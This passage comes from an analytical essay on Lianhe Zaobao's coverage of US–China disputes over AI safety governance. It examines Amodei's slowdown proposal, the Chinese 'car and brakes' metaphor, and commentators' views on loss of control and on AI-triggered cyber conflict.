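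Liu then cited Global Times, a party-owned newspaper that had called the slowdown argument a "Cold War script" aimed at China and accused Amodei of using the public interest and "national security" as cover for protecting a monopoly. Liu identified Global Times as Chinese official media, the kind of disclosure the Post found missing from Zaobao's columns by party officials.

The report also gives Amodei's case in some detail, which makes Beijing's anger easier to understand. Amodei wanted the United States and its allies to slow down on condition that they first increased their lead over China, and described a Chinese victory in AI as a serious danger to the world. To increase the lead, he proposed these measures:

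- a ban on selling China high-performance AI chips and the equipment to make them
- action against chip smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad
- action against the distillation of American models
- better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

Amodei believed these steps could considerably widen the American lead within three to five years, but he also wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss cooperation on safety. Liu added that President Trump opposed slowing down, because America might then lose its lead.

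In 2023, the anonymous reporters charged that Zaobao ran Beijing's narrative on matters not core to Singapore. Liu's report fits that charge only in putting the ministry first. Liu also reports what Amodei wanted and why, including the accusation against China. The scholarly comment is closer to Beijing's position. Zhu Feida, an associate dean at Singapore Management University, told Zaobao that Americans agree on staying ahead of China but disagree about how to do it and how great the risks are. Zhu added that China takes the risks of its models seriously and objects to outsiders treating its AI as a threat. The comment explains China's position but doesn't examine whether its safety work is any good.

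### The car and its brakes

On 21 September Lianhe Zaobao published a longer analysis by Chen Jieming, headlined 既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？ ("Guarding against loss of control but unwilling to fall behind: are China and the US going separate ways on AI *anquan* governance?"). *Anquan* can mean safety or security, but Chen means safety here, because the headline begins with loss of control (失控).

Chen said both countries worry that AI may escape human control. Some American technology leaders want the whole field to slow down, while China prefers to speed up development and regulate safety as it goes. Chen compared this to driving. The Americans fear a car going too fast will get out of control, and the Chinese want to fit good brakes so it can go faster and more steadily. The comparison works especially well in Chinese, which uses the same word, 失控, for a skidding car and a rogue AI.

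Chen's brake image also favours the Chinese side. A driver gives up very little by fitting brakes, and the image assumes that somebody knows how to build them. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI's abilities may be growing faster than the means of restraining it. A policy of accelerating with good brakes assumes that those means will keep up, which Amodei questions.

Chen put the comparison in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone, so a reader could easily take it for Zaobao's own. Later, the article attributes the same comparison to Li Mingjie (李名杰), a programme manager at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang had already compared AI safety to a car's brakes at the Davos forum in January 2025. Chen probably took the metaphor from Li or from general Chinese usage, and in either case Zaobao's summary of the disagreement uses one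 side's metaphor.

Li traced the disagreement to different ideas of what AI is. People in Silicon Valley talk mostly about superintelligence, which could give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage and might also be too powerful for humans to manage. Chinese policymakers more often think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, useful for upgrading industry. On that view, there is much less reason to expect AI to escape human control.

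Chen also reported a simpler explanation from Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Xu suggested that American companies may already have noticed risks that Chinese developers have not, and that Chinese companies may need to come closer to the American level before they see them. This is an unusual admission from a senior Chinese executive. His explanation implies that the Chinese preference for speed could change as Chinese models improve, which is less likely if Li is right about a difference in outlook.

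Lin Ching-fu (林勤富), who directs a law and technology institute at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told Zaobao that different systems express the same uncertainty in different policy language. Lin thought both governments start from the need to develop AI quickly, and that competition leaves each with fewer choices. Lin's view makes the contrast in Chen's opening look too neat. Chen compares some American company leaders with the Chinese state, although the American president had just rejected the slowdown.

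The only practical proposal Chen reported was US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's suggestion to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI accidents serious enough to affect national security. China had not yet said whether it agreed, and the talks did not cover American limits on chip exports. The caption to the main photograph describes AI as a governance issue outside the technology contest between the two powers, but Zaobao's editors tagged the article "US–China tech war".

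### Outside commentators on control and war

Lianhe Zaobao's opinion pieces went further than its news reports. On 13 September it published a commentary by Zhao Quan (赵全) urging Trump and Xi Jinping to coordinate on AI at their coming summit in Washington. Zhao wrote that the agenda seemed to be about keeping powerful models secure and away from terrorists and criminals, while disputes over chips and distillation were getting in the way. Zhao argued that all of these issues rest on the unexamined premise that AI is a tool and will remain under human control. According to Zhao, nobody was asking what happens when the tool turns into something much more powerful.

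AI Singapore's director had stated almost exactly that premise to the paper in January 2024. If Zhao is right, training people to use AI properly cannot be enough, because the danger would remain even if every user behaved well. Zhao wanted governments, led by the United States and China, to start drafting rules for humans and AI to live together, so that the rules would be ready if monitors confirmed warning signs agreed in advance. Governments would not have to settle now how near the danger is, but the United States and China would still have to agree on the signs and who watches for them.

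In a commentary of 7 October about preventing an AI world war, Yang Song (杨颂) and Zhang Huyue (张湖月) argued that warnings of human extinction often overlook a more immediate risk, a war that starts with an attack no human intended or approved. They wrote that AI is getting better at finding software flaws and carrying out complex cyber operations, and that attackers have an advantage over defenders, so even the country with the best models remains exposed. A government whose power grid or banks fail may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

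This shared weakness gives both sides a reason for restraint. Yang and Zhang cited a precedent, the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property online for commercial gain. Security companies afterwards recorded far fewer attacks from groups in China. Yang and Zhang conceded that the fall had begun before the agreement and may have reflected a reorganization of China's military and cyber agencies. The precedent is also weak because a government can order its own agencies to stop commercial theft, but an order does not help much against an attack that nobody ordered.

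### What Zaobao had already printed by 2025

Lianhe Zaobao had published several of these ideas earlier, usually in pieces by outside contributors. In September 2024 Ho Teck Hua called AI a general-purpose technology, as Chinese policymakers do in Li Mingjie's account. In January 2025 Bai and Liu complained that competition was crowding out the question of human control, which is close to Zhao's argument. They also wrote about balancing security with development, two aims that are paired in Article 3 of the Interim Measures. In Chen's article, China prefers to develop quickly and regulate along the way, which is a looser version of the same idea.

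Those earlier pieces do not include the argument over who should slow down, which Bai and Liu had avoided. In September 2026, Zaobao's readers could compare three answers: Amodei wanted America to slow down once it was further ahead, Trump did not want it to slow down at all, and Beijing saw the proposal as a way to hold China back. Chen wrote that the two countries' choices depend partly on who would lose competitive ground by slowing down.
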